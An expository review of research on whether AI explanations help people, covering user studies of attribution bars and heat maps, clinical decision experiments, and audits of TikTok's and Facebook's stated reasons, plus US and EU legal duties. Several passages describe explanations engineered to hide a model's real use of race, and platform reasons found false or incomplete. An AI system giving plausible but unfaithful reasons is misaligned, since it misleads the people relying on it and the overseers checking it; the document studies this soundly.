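Guessing between "true" and "false" would give 50% in the first column, so many people learned little from the counterfactual or the model itself. In the second column, guessing among the three answers would give 33%, which is better than people did with the bars. A typical mistake was to accept or reject a claim that raising two of the inputs would increase the predicted risk, even though the bars showed how much the model relied on those inputs but not whether raising them would increase or decrease the risk.

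People rated the map and the bars as the easiest to understand, but these were also the displays they most often read too much into. With the bars, people who wrongly judged the unanswerable statement true or false were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell. A user's confidence or high rating for ease is therefore not evidence that they understood the bars.

People may have chosen "cannot infer" for the counterfactual because they found it confusing, so its 39% may not mean that they understood its limits better. Across all four explanations, people could barely tell when that answer was right. They chose it about 27% of the time when it was right and, by the same estimates, about 19% of the time when it was wrong.

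### Finding out how little one has understood

People often think they understand how a thing works until they have to explain it, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for this illusion using SHAPTable, a table of 16 loan requests. The table shaded each fact about a borrower red if the fact raised the predicted risk of default and blue if it lowered the risk. Users could load more requests or invent one and see its score.

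In an online study, 107 people rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several stages. Their average rating was 4.33 when they had seen only the model's predictions, and 4.75 after they explored the shaded table. They then wrote how they thought the model worked and answered eight questions about what it would predict. After they saw their results, the average fell to 3.64, lower than before they had seen any explanation.

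The online participants got 2.66 of the eight questions right on average, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Another 40 people did the study with a moderator and took longer. They got 2.85 right, and their average rating fell from 4.60 to 3.95 right after they wrote down their explanation. The online group's rating barely changed at that stage, so asking people to explain a model to themselves may help only if they make an effort.

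The questions were hard. Six asked people to pick the correct fifth of the risk scale, and a typical wrong answer was close to the right one. Everyone saw the shading before taking the test, so the study can't show how much they learned from it. It does show that the rise in people's ratings after they saw the explanations was a poor indicator of how well they could use them.

Six participants thought aloud, and their comments revealed one source of the trouble. They looked for general rules in the colours, then found exceptions and didn't know how much weight to give them. Some assumed that an input must always push the decision in the same direction, and called the model illogical when it didn't. When a display shows only single decisions, readers have to work out the whole model for themselves, which is difficult because inputs also have combined effects.

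### Whether heat maps help people predict a model

If a heat map helps people understand how a model works, they should be able to predict its answers to new images. Colin, Fel and colleagues tested this in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* with 1,150 people recruited online. Participants studied images and the model's answers, with or without heat maps, and then predicted its answers to new images without any maps. Hiding the maps during the test matters because a map can reveal the answer without helping people understand the model. Participants who studied maps unrelated to the model did about as well as those who saw none.

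The results depended on the task. One model used the background to tell huskies from wolves. By the last session, people who had studied GradCAM maps predicted its answers correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people without maps. Maps also helped with a model that sorted leaves into two plant families, where people who had seen plain gradient maps were right 82% to 89% of the time across three sessions, compared with 70% to 79% for people without maps. With a model that often confused two species of fox, none of the six kinds of map made a detectable difference. Each group had only about 30 people, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

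Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed with the foxes because a map shows which parts of an image influenced the model, but not which features of those parts mattered. If the map highlights an ear on both species, the viewer still doesn't know whether the model used its shape, size or colour. Consistent with this, maps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike. The explanation is reasonable, but three tasks are too few to confirm it.

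The maps that scored best on the deletion test were not the most helpful to people, and if anything, higher-scoring maps were slightly less helpful. A developer therefore can't use a deletion score in place of a test with people. The result doesn't show that faithfulness is useless to readers, because deletion scores depend heavily on what replaces the deleted pixels.

*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) reports a test of whether ideal maps, made by hand, would help people where real ones fail. Participants with some machine-learning experience chose which of two models would be more likely to recognise correctly whether a photo contained a train or a bus. The ideal maps followed simple rules, and the difference between the two models' maps always indicated the right choice. People who had these maps throughout chose correctly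 75.6% of the time, compared with 67.8% for people with no maps, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The study is too small to settle whether the ideal map helped. It divided 43 people among seven conditions, or about six in each, so the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 21. People with the ideal maps still got a quarter of the answers wrong, although the maps contained every answer. Nobody had told them the rules, and their descriptions of what the highlighting meant varied widely.

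In a second task, people predicted whether blurring part of a photo would change a model's answer. Most people without heat maps noticed that the answer didn't change if the model had found no train or bus in the original photo. Only 12.5% of people with real heat maps mentioned this pattern. The maps may have drawn attention to details of single images and away from the pattern across them, but the groups were again tiny.

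### Comparing the formats

These studies don't identify a best format, partly because each format answers different questions. People misread every format when they look for an answer it doesn't contain. Counterfactuals look safer than bars in the 200-person study, but seven of the nine interviewees wrongly assumed that the inputs in a counterfactual were the most important ones.

Conversation with a chatbot has the best test results, but the online experiment didn't compare it with printing the same information beside the chart. The benefit may have come from the information itself, from getting it in response to a question, or from having to ask questions. The comparison is worth making because a printed note would be cheaper and would reach people who never ask.

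None of these experiments tested bars with a margin of error. The closest evidence comes from four of the clinicians, who complained that the two-part rule's risk range of 67% to 100% was too wide to help them decide which patient to see first. It is still unclear whether readers would understand a range around each bar or ignore it.

### Design choices the evidence supports

The best-supported choice is to tell readers which questions they can't answer from a chart and to give them a display that they can use instead, at the point where they are likely to want it. For a loan refusal, this means putting a "what if" slider next to the bars and explaining why it is there. Adding the slider without the explanation risks repeating what happened with the three-chart dashboard.

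There is less direct evidence for naming the baseline and the units, because none of these studies compared labelled and unlabelled bars. The reasons to name them are the clinicians' confusion and the way contributions are calculated. A table of counterfactuals should also be labelled so that readers don't mistake its alternatives for a sequence. It should leave out impossible changes, since one clinician noticed that the prototype had suggested a fatal sodium level.

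Training for staff who use a system every day could include predicting the model's output for a few cases and then seeing the answers. In Chromik and colleagues' study, 69% of the online group and 85% of the moderated group agreed that this helped them judge their own understanding. It might make users more cautious, but it may not improve their decisions.

At the first lender, the text under the bars could read, "These bars compare your score of 56 with the average applicant's 40. They don't show what would happen if your income changed. You can use the slider to find out." Before adopting this text, the lender could show one group of people the bars with the text and slider, and another group only the bars. It could then ask both groups whether earning more would lower the score of an applicant whose income bar is −2. People who see only the bars should answer that they can't tell, while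 those with the slider should be able to find out.

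## Experiments on decisions made with the display

A loan officer who understands the bars can still follow bad advice, and misreading them doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. To test whether a display improves decisions, researchers give people cases with known answers and compare how many they get right with and without the display.

### Separating the explanation from the advice

A good experiment has three conditions: people decide alone, with the AI's advice, and with the advice plus an explanation. The effect of the explanation is the difference between the last two. If researchers compare only the first and third, they can't tell whether an improvement came from the explanation or from the advice.

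The AI also has to be wrong about some of the cases. Researchers use the term "overreliance" for following wrong AI advice, and reducing it is one of the main hopes for explanations.

Measuring how often people agree with the AI is easier than measuring how often they decide correctly, because it doesn't require knowing the right answers. But a good display and a bad one can produce the same rate of agreement. Suppose a lender's AI advises on 100 applications and is right about 80 of them, and two groups of loan officers see different displays.

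| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Agreement with the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display A | 80 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 90 | 90 |
| Display B | 70 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 90 | 70 |

Both groups agree with the AI 90 times, but officers with display A make 20 more correct decisions than the other group. Officers who always followed the advice would get 80 right, so people do better than the AI only if they reject more wrong recommendations than right ones.

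The measured benefit of an explanation also depends on how accurate the AI is in the experiment. Suppose an explanation raises the share of advice that officers follow by 10 percentage points, whether the advice is right or wrong. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the officers' accuracy rises by 8 points. If it is right half the time, their accuracy stays the same. In both cases, the explanation doesn't help them tell good advice from bad. Real explanations can have this effect. Bansal and others found in 2021 that explanations made people agree with an AI more often regardless of whether it was correct, as Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. Researchers therefore need to report results separately for the cases the AI got right and the cases it got wrong.

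### Neurosurgeons and a heat map

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, most still in training, to judge up to 25 brain scans each. The surgeons decided whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower grade. For each scan they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and could change theirs, then saw a heat map and could change their answer again. The AI was right about 22 of the 25 scans. The researchers chose SmoothGrad to make the heat maps after comparing 16 explanation methods, because it did best on their tests of faithfulness.

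The surgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the advice and 88.5% with the heat map as well. The last increase was not statistically significant, and the surgeons never did significantly better than the AI's 88%. Agreement with the AI rose from 81.0% to 86.8% and then 87.2%.

The paper's counts of 759 individual decisions also show how often the surgeons were right when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

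| Surgeons' accuracy | AI right (670 decisions) | AI wrong (89 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 86% | 56% |
| With advice | 91% | 47% |
| With advice and heat map | 92% | 48% |

The AI's advice made surgeons more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and it helped overall because it was usually right. The heat map led them to change only 13 decisions, nine for the better and four for the worse. When the AI was wrong, the net gain from the map was one decision.

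Jin and colleagues think the map failed because it showed where the AI had looked without describing any clinical feature that a surgeon could assess. Colin and colleagues gave a similar reason why heat maps failed with the two species of fox. The order of the steps may also have mattered, because surgeons had already answered twice before they saw the map. They might have paid more attention to it if it had arrived with the advice. Many weren't interested in the map, and 23 of the 35 asked for an explanation on fewer than 30% of the scans. They were more likely to ask when they disagreed with the AI, which is when a good explanation would be most useful.

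### A biased model with visible faults

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested the suggestion in regulatory guidance that explanations would protect clinicians from a model's errors. The study gave them a model with a systematic bias, unlike the neurosurgeons' AI, which made ordinary mistakes. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

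Participants first diagnosed two patients without AI, and 73.0% of their diagnoses were correct. They then diagnosed three patients with advice from an ordinary model and three with advice from a biased one. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. The table shows the change in accuracy from 73.0%, in percentage points.

| | Advice only | Advice and heat map |
|---|---|---|
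| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did about two points better than those who didn't, but that difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even a gain of 7.2 would leave the clinicians about four points worse off than with no AI.

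Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, that the maps showed the biased model using only parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of maps that highlighted low bone density in patients over 80. The team expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the model.

So an explanation can reveal a fault without changing the decision. The results don't show whether clinicians ignored the maps, misunderstood them, or saw the problem and followed the advice anyway. Asking them after each case what the model had relied on would help distinguish these. The study was an online survey, and clinicians might look more carefully at a map when a real patient is involved.

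### Placebo bars and shuffled contributions

People may respond to having an explanation, whatever it contains. To test for this, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, used random bars as a placebo. They showed 796 people explanations of pairs of models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings, and asked which model in each pair would be more accurate. Some explanations came from a real explanation method, and the rest were random bars that looked the same.

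People chose correctly 61.6% of the time with SHAP bars and 54.8% with random ones. With random bars, they were right 60.2% of the time on one version of the data and 49.5% on the other. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people were using another part of the screen, which showed how far off each model's prediction was. Always choosing the model with the smaller error would have been right for six of the ten listings in the first version and five of the ten in the second.

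In one version of the task, people scored 69.5% with SHAP bars and 60.2% with random bars, which served as a placebo. SHAP bars beat the placebo by only about 9 points, though they beat chance by nearly 20. On the same version, people scored just 46.7% with bars taken directly from the formula of a simple weighted-sum model. These bars described a different pair of models from the SHAP bars, so the comparison isn't exact, but faithful bars clearly didn't guarantee good choices. People were also choosing between models, which is a different task from following advice on a case.

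*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of false explanations with doctors. Eight clinicians in China chose insulin doses for 40 patient records, with at least a week between rounds. On average, their doses differed from an expert panel's by 1.14 units when they worked alone, 1.01 when they saw the AI's dose, and 0.89 when they also saw an explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The clinicians' confidence rose at each step, from 7.18 to 7.79 to 8.49 out of 10.

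The researchers then shuffled the explanations for ten cases, without telling the clinicians, so that the contributions were matched to the wrong inputs. They had experts check that none of the shuffled explanations made medical sense by accident. With these explanations, the display helped less and sometimes did harm, especially among the less experienced clinicians.

That result is worrying, but the measure of benefit combined dose accuracy with the clinician's confidence. Losing confidence is a sensible reaction to a nonsensical explanation, so part of the fall in measured benefit may not have been harmful. Eight clinicians and ten cases are also too few to estimate the size of the effect. *Imperfections of XAI* (2025) reports a larger experiment on the same question, in which incorrect explanations affected both reliance and joint performance among 136 people.

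Another limitation of the insulin study is that its "good" explanations weren't necessarily faithful, because the researchers had adjusted them to fit medical knowledge. One rule, for example, stopped the explanation from presenting a rise in blood glucose as a reason for less insulin. The rules didn't change the model that chose the dose, so if the model did treat rising glucose as a reason for less insulin, the adjusted explanation would hide a dangerous fault. The experiment therefore compared plausible explanations with implausible ones, but didn't test an explanation that was plausible and wrong.

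### A bail model that used race

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested explanations of that kind. Their model predicted whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime, and it used race and gender. They first asked 47 law students which facts such a model should and shouldn't use. The students most clearly wanted race and gender excluded, and most wanted the model to use previous jail terms and missed court dates, neither of which it used.

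Later, 41 of the students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four | 70% |
| Explanation with jail terms and missed court dates only | 88% |

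By the paper's calculation, students were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model after the last explanation as after seeing the model itself. This ratio is unreliable because only about ten students saw each version. Just one student (9.1%) trusted the model after seeing it directly, and a second would have roughly halved the ratio. The gap between one student in ten and nearly nine in ten is much harder to put down to chance. However, the participants were students assessing a model rather than judges deciding whether to release someone.

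All three explanations gave the same prediction as the model for at least 97% of defendants, so no one could have spotted a problem from a high fidelity score. The students also knew from the instructions that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Most apparently still trusted the model when the list of inputs looked right.

### What doctors and laypeople go by

The law students had no direct measure of whether an explanation was faithful. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people would use such a measure if they were given one. The researchers asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students to recommend or reject imaginary models that classified images. Each explanation had a heat map that highlighted either a relevant or an irrelevant area, and a faithfulness score close to 0 or 1. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from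 −2 for rejecting the model to +2 for recommending it.

For chest X-rays, the doctors' trust was higher when the map highlighted a relevant area rather than an irrelevant one, by 1.8 points when the faithfulness score was high and 1.1 points when it was low. Raising the score increased trust less, by 0.8 points with a relevant area and 0.1 with an irrelevant one. Neither of these increases was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

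The effect seems to come from knowing the subject, not from being a doctor. When the researchers taught students to tell male butterflies from female ones, the students also based their judgments on whether the map highlighted the relevant part of the wing. People who know what a good reason looks like seem to check whether the map shows one, and pay little attention to whether the model used it.

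Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople, by contrast, base their trust on faithfulness. The evidence for this is thin, because only one of the four relevant tests was significant, the one with butterfly images. Students looking at X-rays, which they couldn't interpret, barely responded to the score. The score also measured fidelity on similar images rather than faithfulness. A loan screen would not normally show even that score, so an applicant who wanted to judge an explanation by its faithfulness would have no measure of it.

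### Noticing faults in a language model's reasoning

A written rationale gives the reader more to check than a heat map does. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people check such rationales. Each of 800 people saw one picture and description of a social situation, with a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable and the reasoning behind it. In most cases the researchers had edited the reasoning so that it left out an important step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail.

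| Reasoning | Readers who said it contained an error | Trust in the system (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No error added | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Step left out | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People noticed most contradictions and invented details, which they could find by comparing the reasoning with itself or with the picture. They missed most omissions, which leave nothing visibly wrong on the screen. Omissions, which people were worst at noticing, were also the most common fault in the unedited reasoning of six models, and they turn up repeatedly in hint tests of language models' stated reasons.

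Confident wording made readers less likely to notice errors. The paper's estimate implies that readers who would notice half of all errors when the wording is neutral would notice about 38% when it includes phrases such as "it is evident that". The tone had no measurable effect on how much people said they trusted the system, so a survey of trust would not have revealed the drop in errors noticed.

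Trust correlated strongly (0.82) with whether people agreed with the verdict. Park and colleagues infer that people judge the reasoning by its conclusion. That is likely, but the correlation can't rule out that the reasoning persuaded some people of the conclusion. Moral questions are also a hard case because they often have no agreed answer to check the verdict against.

### Reasoning, summaries and arguments on both sides

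Palod and colleagues used questions with definite answers from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited 125 high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight of the AI's answers, half of which were right, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Each group of 25 saw something different beside the answer.

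| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The AI's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the full reasoning and the one-sided argument persuade people to accept both right and wrong answers. Their figures support this only weakly. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by only four points. The paper's measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest when people saw no explanation, at 47.3%.

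The group shown arguments on both sides did best, accepting more right answers and fewer wrong ones. It also had the lowest rate of false trust, at 40.9%. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance. The paper's main text reports no significance tests, and the idea deserves a larger trial.

In 83% of cases, participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. Yet the argument was less direct evidence, because a different model had written it after the AI answered. The AI had written the full reasoning itself while working out its answer. Participants presumably found the argument more helpful because the model that wrote it had been asked to make a case.

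### What the reviews add

Experiments vary widely in task and quality, and their results conflict. The meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) combines results from many of them. People did better with explained advice than with no support, but only slightly better than with advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even this small average benefit may be an overestimate. The type of explanation made no significant difference on its own.

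*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Its summary looks more favourable. Of the studies that explicitly measured each outcome, 24 of 33 found that explanations increased trust and 23 of 34 found that they improved decisions. But some of those results include the effect of the AI's advice as well as the explanation. The review cites the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example of better decisions, although 5.2 of those 6 percentage points came before they saw a heat map. More trust isn't necessarily an improvement either, since it can lead people to follow wrong advice.

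Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong advice. Two found that they did, two found harm, one found no effect, and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the mistakes deliberately added to the AI's advice. In the other, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed. Most of the 51 studies involved ten clinicians or fewer, so the disagreement among the six may reflect small samples as much as real differences between displays.

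In one of the better studies, 45 doctors in a working emergency department received an accurate model's predictions with heat maps, but they didn't change their diagnoses. A display that improves decisions in an experiment, where people have little to do except look at it, may have no effect on a busy ward.

### When an explanation helps

These displays are most promising when the reader can check the reason shown. A large bar for late payments can lead a loan officer to open the payment record and find a mistake in it. The bar only has to direct the officer to a fact worth checking, not persuade anyone. A surgeon shown a patch of colour on a brain scan has much less to look up.

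In a 2025 experiment by Kim and others, described by Palod and colleagues, explanations of a language model's answers to general-knowledge questions made people rely more on the answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or when the explanations contained inconsistencies. People can check a source, and they can recognize an inconsistency as a sign of error without knowing the subject.

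Palod and colleagues' own results are harder to reconcile with the idea that explanations help only readers with independent knowledge. People who said they already knew the answer judged the AI correctly 80% of the time with no explanation, and no type of explanation improved on that. People who said they could not solve the problem were right 46.7% of the time without an explanation and between 51.2% and 58.9% with one. This second group may have been able to spot a bad argument without being able to produce a good one, or the differences may be due to chance, since these groups were small.

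The bail study also shows a limit of knowing the subject. The law students knew that a bail model shouldn't use race, and almost all of them rejected the model when they saw that it did. When the explanation left race out, the same knowledge made them trust the model more, because every reason listed was a good one. People who know the subject can judge whether a reason is acceptable, but they need to test the model to find out whether it used that reason. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students explore how the model treated defendants of different races and genders, and only one of them trusted it. Six people are too few to establish how well this works, but it is the right kind of remedy because it doesn't depend on a single explanation being accurate.

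Jabbour and colleagues found that even a visible fault may not be enough to make people disregard a model. Their clinicians could have avoided the entire loss of accuracy by ignoring the biased model and using their own judgement. The law students may have reacted more strongly because they only had to accept or reject a model, and its use of race was reason enough to reject it. A clinician who sees an irrelevant highlight still has to diagnose the patient, and the model's answer could be right even though the reason is bad.

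The two successful studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review both aimed to stop clinicians from accepting advice too readily. One deliberately added friction, and the other presented contrasting explanations, an approach its designers called "judicial". The second resembles the arguments for and against that did best in the exam experiment. A hospital could try this with the biased chest X-ray model by showing the case for a rival diagnosis beside the case for the AI's. It could then check whether clinicians reject more of the model's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones.

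## Audits, court rulings and legal duties for explanations in public use

People who use an app or apply for a loan can rarely test the model behind an explanation the way six of the law students tested the bail model. An auditor can sometimes check the explanation anyway by arranging to know a relevant fact in advance, such as everything an account has done or the exact audience an advertiser requested, and comparing it with the reason shown on the screen. Such audits have found that both TikTok and Facebook gave reasons that were misleading or badly incomplete, and in TikTok's case false. Lawmakers and courts now require explanations for some important decisions. Several of their rules require these explanations to be accurate, but none specifies a test for accuracy.

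### TikTok's reasons for recommending a video

TikTok lets users ask why it recommended a video. Pixel Envy's *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them* quotes the company's announcement that the tool will help people understand why they got a particular video. When a dot.LA reporter tried it, the explanation for one video was "you shared similar videos". The reporter couldn't tell whether "similar" referred to recipes, a popular Christmas song or videos with about as many likes.

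*Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) tested whether TikTok's stated reasons for recommending videos were true by comparing them with the activity of automated accounts that the researchers controlled. One account had never posted a comment, yet TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to that account. The explanations also always included some generic reasons, such as the video's popularity in the user's country.

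The 34% covers only reasons that were impossible given the account's activity, such as a reason about comments shown to an account that had never commented. It is therefore not an error rate for TikTok's explanations as a whole. The audit would have missed any reason that mentioned a real action with no effect on the recommendation, because having commented doesn't prove that TikTok chose the video for that reason. Generic reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country, may well be true, but they apply to many other videos too, so they don't explain why TikTok picked this one.

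The finding may also be out of date. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to repeat earlier audits of how the app personalises its feed. The work took about nine person-months over five months, and they had to rewrite the audit software because the platform had changed. The results had changed too. An earlier study had found that following an account affected the feed most, but in January and February 2025 watching a video had the strongest effect, and following didn't seem to work at all through the website. Choosing a different measure could also completely change the findings of the same audit. The researchers borrowed some measures from Mousavi and colleagues but didn't retest the explanations, so it is unclear whether TikTok still gives impossible reasons.

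A newer audit, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), examines the controls TikTok offers users. The researchers gave accounts a history of watching videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting. They copied each history into several new accounts, confirmed that TikTok treated the copies alike, and then made the copies behave differently. Marking videos "Not Interested" usually reduced a topic more than skipping them did. But when accounts began watching the topic again, it often came to dominate their feeds.

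The same copying technique would provide a stronger test of the displayed reasons. An auditor could have one copy of an account comment on cooking videos while the other watches the same videos without commenting. If the two feeds stay alike, the comments had no effect, and any explanation that cites them is wrong even though the user did comment.

### Facebook's reasons for showing an advertisement

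Facebook advertisers choose whom to reach, so researchers who buy an advertisement themselves know its true targeting. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues did this in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018). They recruited 35 volunteers, mostly through co-workers and families, to install a browser extension, which collected 26,173 advertisements along with the text behind Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button. They then ran 135 campaigns of their own, which suggested holidays in Saarbrücken or Nice, and aimed them at the volunteers. Of these, 96 reached at least one volunteer, producing 254 explanations.

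The table compares the researchers' settings with the explanations. Some campaigns count in more than one row.

| What the researchers chose | Campaigns | What Facebook's explanation gave |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three attributes that a user had to have together | 79 | Only one of them |
| Two attributes of the same type | 23 | Always the more common one |
| An attribute that ruled a user out | 3 | No mention of it |
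| No location | 65 | The user's own location, as a possible reason |
| An attribute supplied by the data broker Acxiom | 3 | Acxiom's name, but not the attribute |

For example, when a campaign required an interest in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), Facebook named video games. When the attributes were of different types, it followed a fixed order: demographic facts, interests, contact details the advertiser had uploaded, then behaviour.

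A common attribute is usually the least informative, because it narrows the audience the least. It could also hide a sensitive one. If an advertiser targeting people interested in a particular disease added an interest in music, the explanation under this rule would mention only music, and it would still be true. Facebook told Quartz that it aims to catch malicious advertisers when it reviews advertisements before publication. That might stop some of them, but a user who saw an advertisement that got through could not tell from the explanation that the advertiser had used a sensitive attribute.

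Facebook introduced the invented locations with the words "There may be other reasons", so Andreou and colleagues classed these explanations as misleading rather than incorrect. They did not think Facebook had misled users on purpose. A user would still reasonably conclude that the advertiser was targeting people in their town, even though it had never specified one.

Even a complete list of the advertiser's choices would have only partly explained why a user saw an advertisement. Andreou and colleagues describe three processes: Facebook infers facts about its users, an advertiser selects an audience from those facts, and an auction decides which advertisement each user sees. The button's explanation covered only the second. If an advertiser selects an audience of a million people and Facebook shows the advertisement to a tenth of them, the explanation doesn't show why a user was in that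 tenth. Similarly, the nurses saw contributions from the workload model but not from the program that assigned their shifts.

These results describe Facebook in 2017 and early 2018. The company began giving more detailed reasons in 2019, so the limit of one attribute no longer applies. The study had few volunteers, but one counterexample is enough to show that explanations can be incomplete. The small sample is a greater weakness for the finding that attribute types follow a fixed order, which rests on 61 campaigns, with some combinations tested only once.

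### Refusal notices in the United States

Researchers can test an advertising system by buying advertisements, but they can't easily test a lender's decisions in a similar way, so applicants depend on what the lender tells them. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. Specific reasons let applicants correct mistakes in their records and make it harder for a lender to conceal discrimination.

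The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives to accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. The lender must include every factor that was a principal reason, even one that would puzzle the applicant, such as the age of a car. It doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

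The commentary describes two acceptable ways for lenders that use a scoring system to choose the reasons they give. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. It then lists the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average. The law therefore lets the lender choose the baseline, which can change which reasons the notice lists.

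The first lender refuses anyone who scores 50 or above, and its applicant scored 56. Suppose the people who narrowly passed have, on average, four late payments, use 50% of their card limits and earn $65,000. Their average score is 49.

| Input | Compared with all applicants (average score 40) | Compared with those who narrowly passed (average score 49) |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +12 | 0 |
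| Card balance | +6 | +4 |
| Income | −2 | +3 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and card balance under the first method, but card balance and income under the second. Both methods are acceptable, and both notices would be accurate. But if three of the four late payments belong to someone else with the same name, only the first notice gives the applicant a reason to look for the mistake. The second method uses the kind of baseline that Shanklin and colleagues recommend for explaining a refusal, and its notice shows that a higher income would help, which the first notice doesn't.

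The two methods described in the commentary suit scorecards, which give each factor its own points. For other models, the lender needs another method, such as Shapley values. The commentary allows this if the results are substantially similar to those of either described method, but that is hard to check when neither can be applied directly to the model.

Caraker and colleagues showed that rankings of similar inputs are unstable, so retraining can also change the reasons. An applicant might get a notice in March that lists the debt ratio as the reason for denial, pay off some debt, and get another in June that lists income. Both notices could be accurate, since each describes the model that made that decision. To show this later, the lender would have to keep every version of the model and its comparison group.

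In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, warned lenders in a circular that using a complex model did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. It added that post hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate them. In a second circular, in 2023, it told lenders not to choose the closest reason on the government's sample form if it wasn't the actual one. The Bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents.

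The withdrawal didn't change the statute or the regulation, so lenders must still give applicants specific and accurate reasons. They no longer have a federal agency's explicit statement that they need to check a post hoc explanation before relying on it. A careful lender would check anyway, because an unfaithful explanation could make its notices inaccurate. Colorado is also due to introduce rules on automated decisions in January 2027, under the state law SB 26-189.

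### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The leading case in the European Union began when a phone company in Austria refused a customer, called CK in court papers, a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. It refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated CK's finances as inadequate. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't given CK enough information. The city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the finding, and a Vienna court then asked the EU Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

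The Court ruled in February 2025 that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The person should be able to tell which of their data the company used and how. The Court suggested that it could be sufficient to say how far different data would have changed the result.

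At the first lender, a counterfactual explanation could do this by telling the applicant that two late payments instead of four would have led to approval. The applicant can check its facts and arithmetic. But a true counterfactual can still leave out a deciding factor. The lender that refuses people with one late payment only if they live in a certain district could truthfully tell an applicant from there that a clean record would have led to approval, without revealing that a different address would have too. The Court's requirement to explain the principles "actually applied" seems to rule out that omission, though the Court didn't say how to detect it.

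Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides what the person may see. A national law can't decide in advance that the company's interests always prevail. This confidential review would give an authority much of the information it needs to test an explanation, information that the person affected almost never has.

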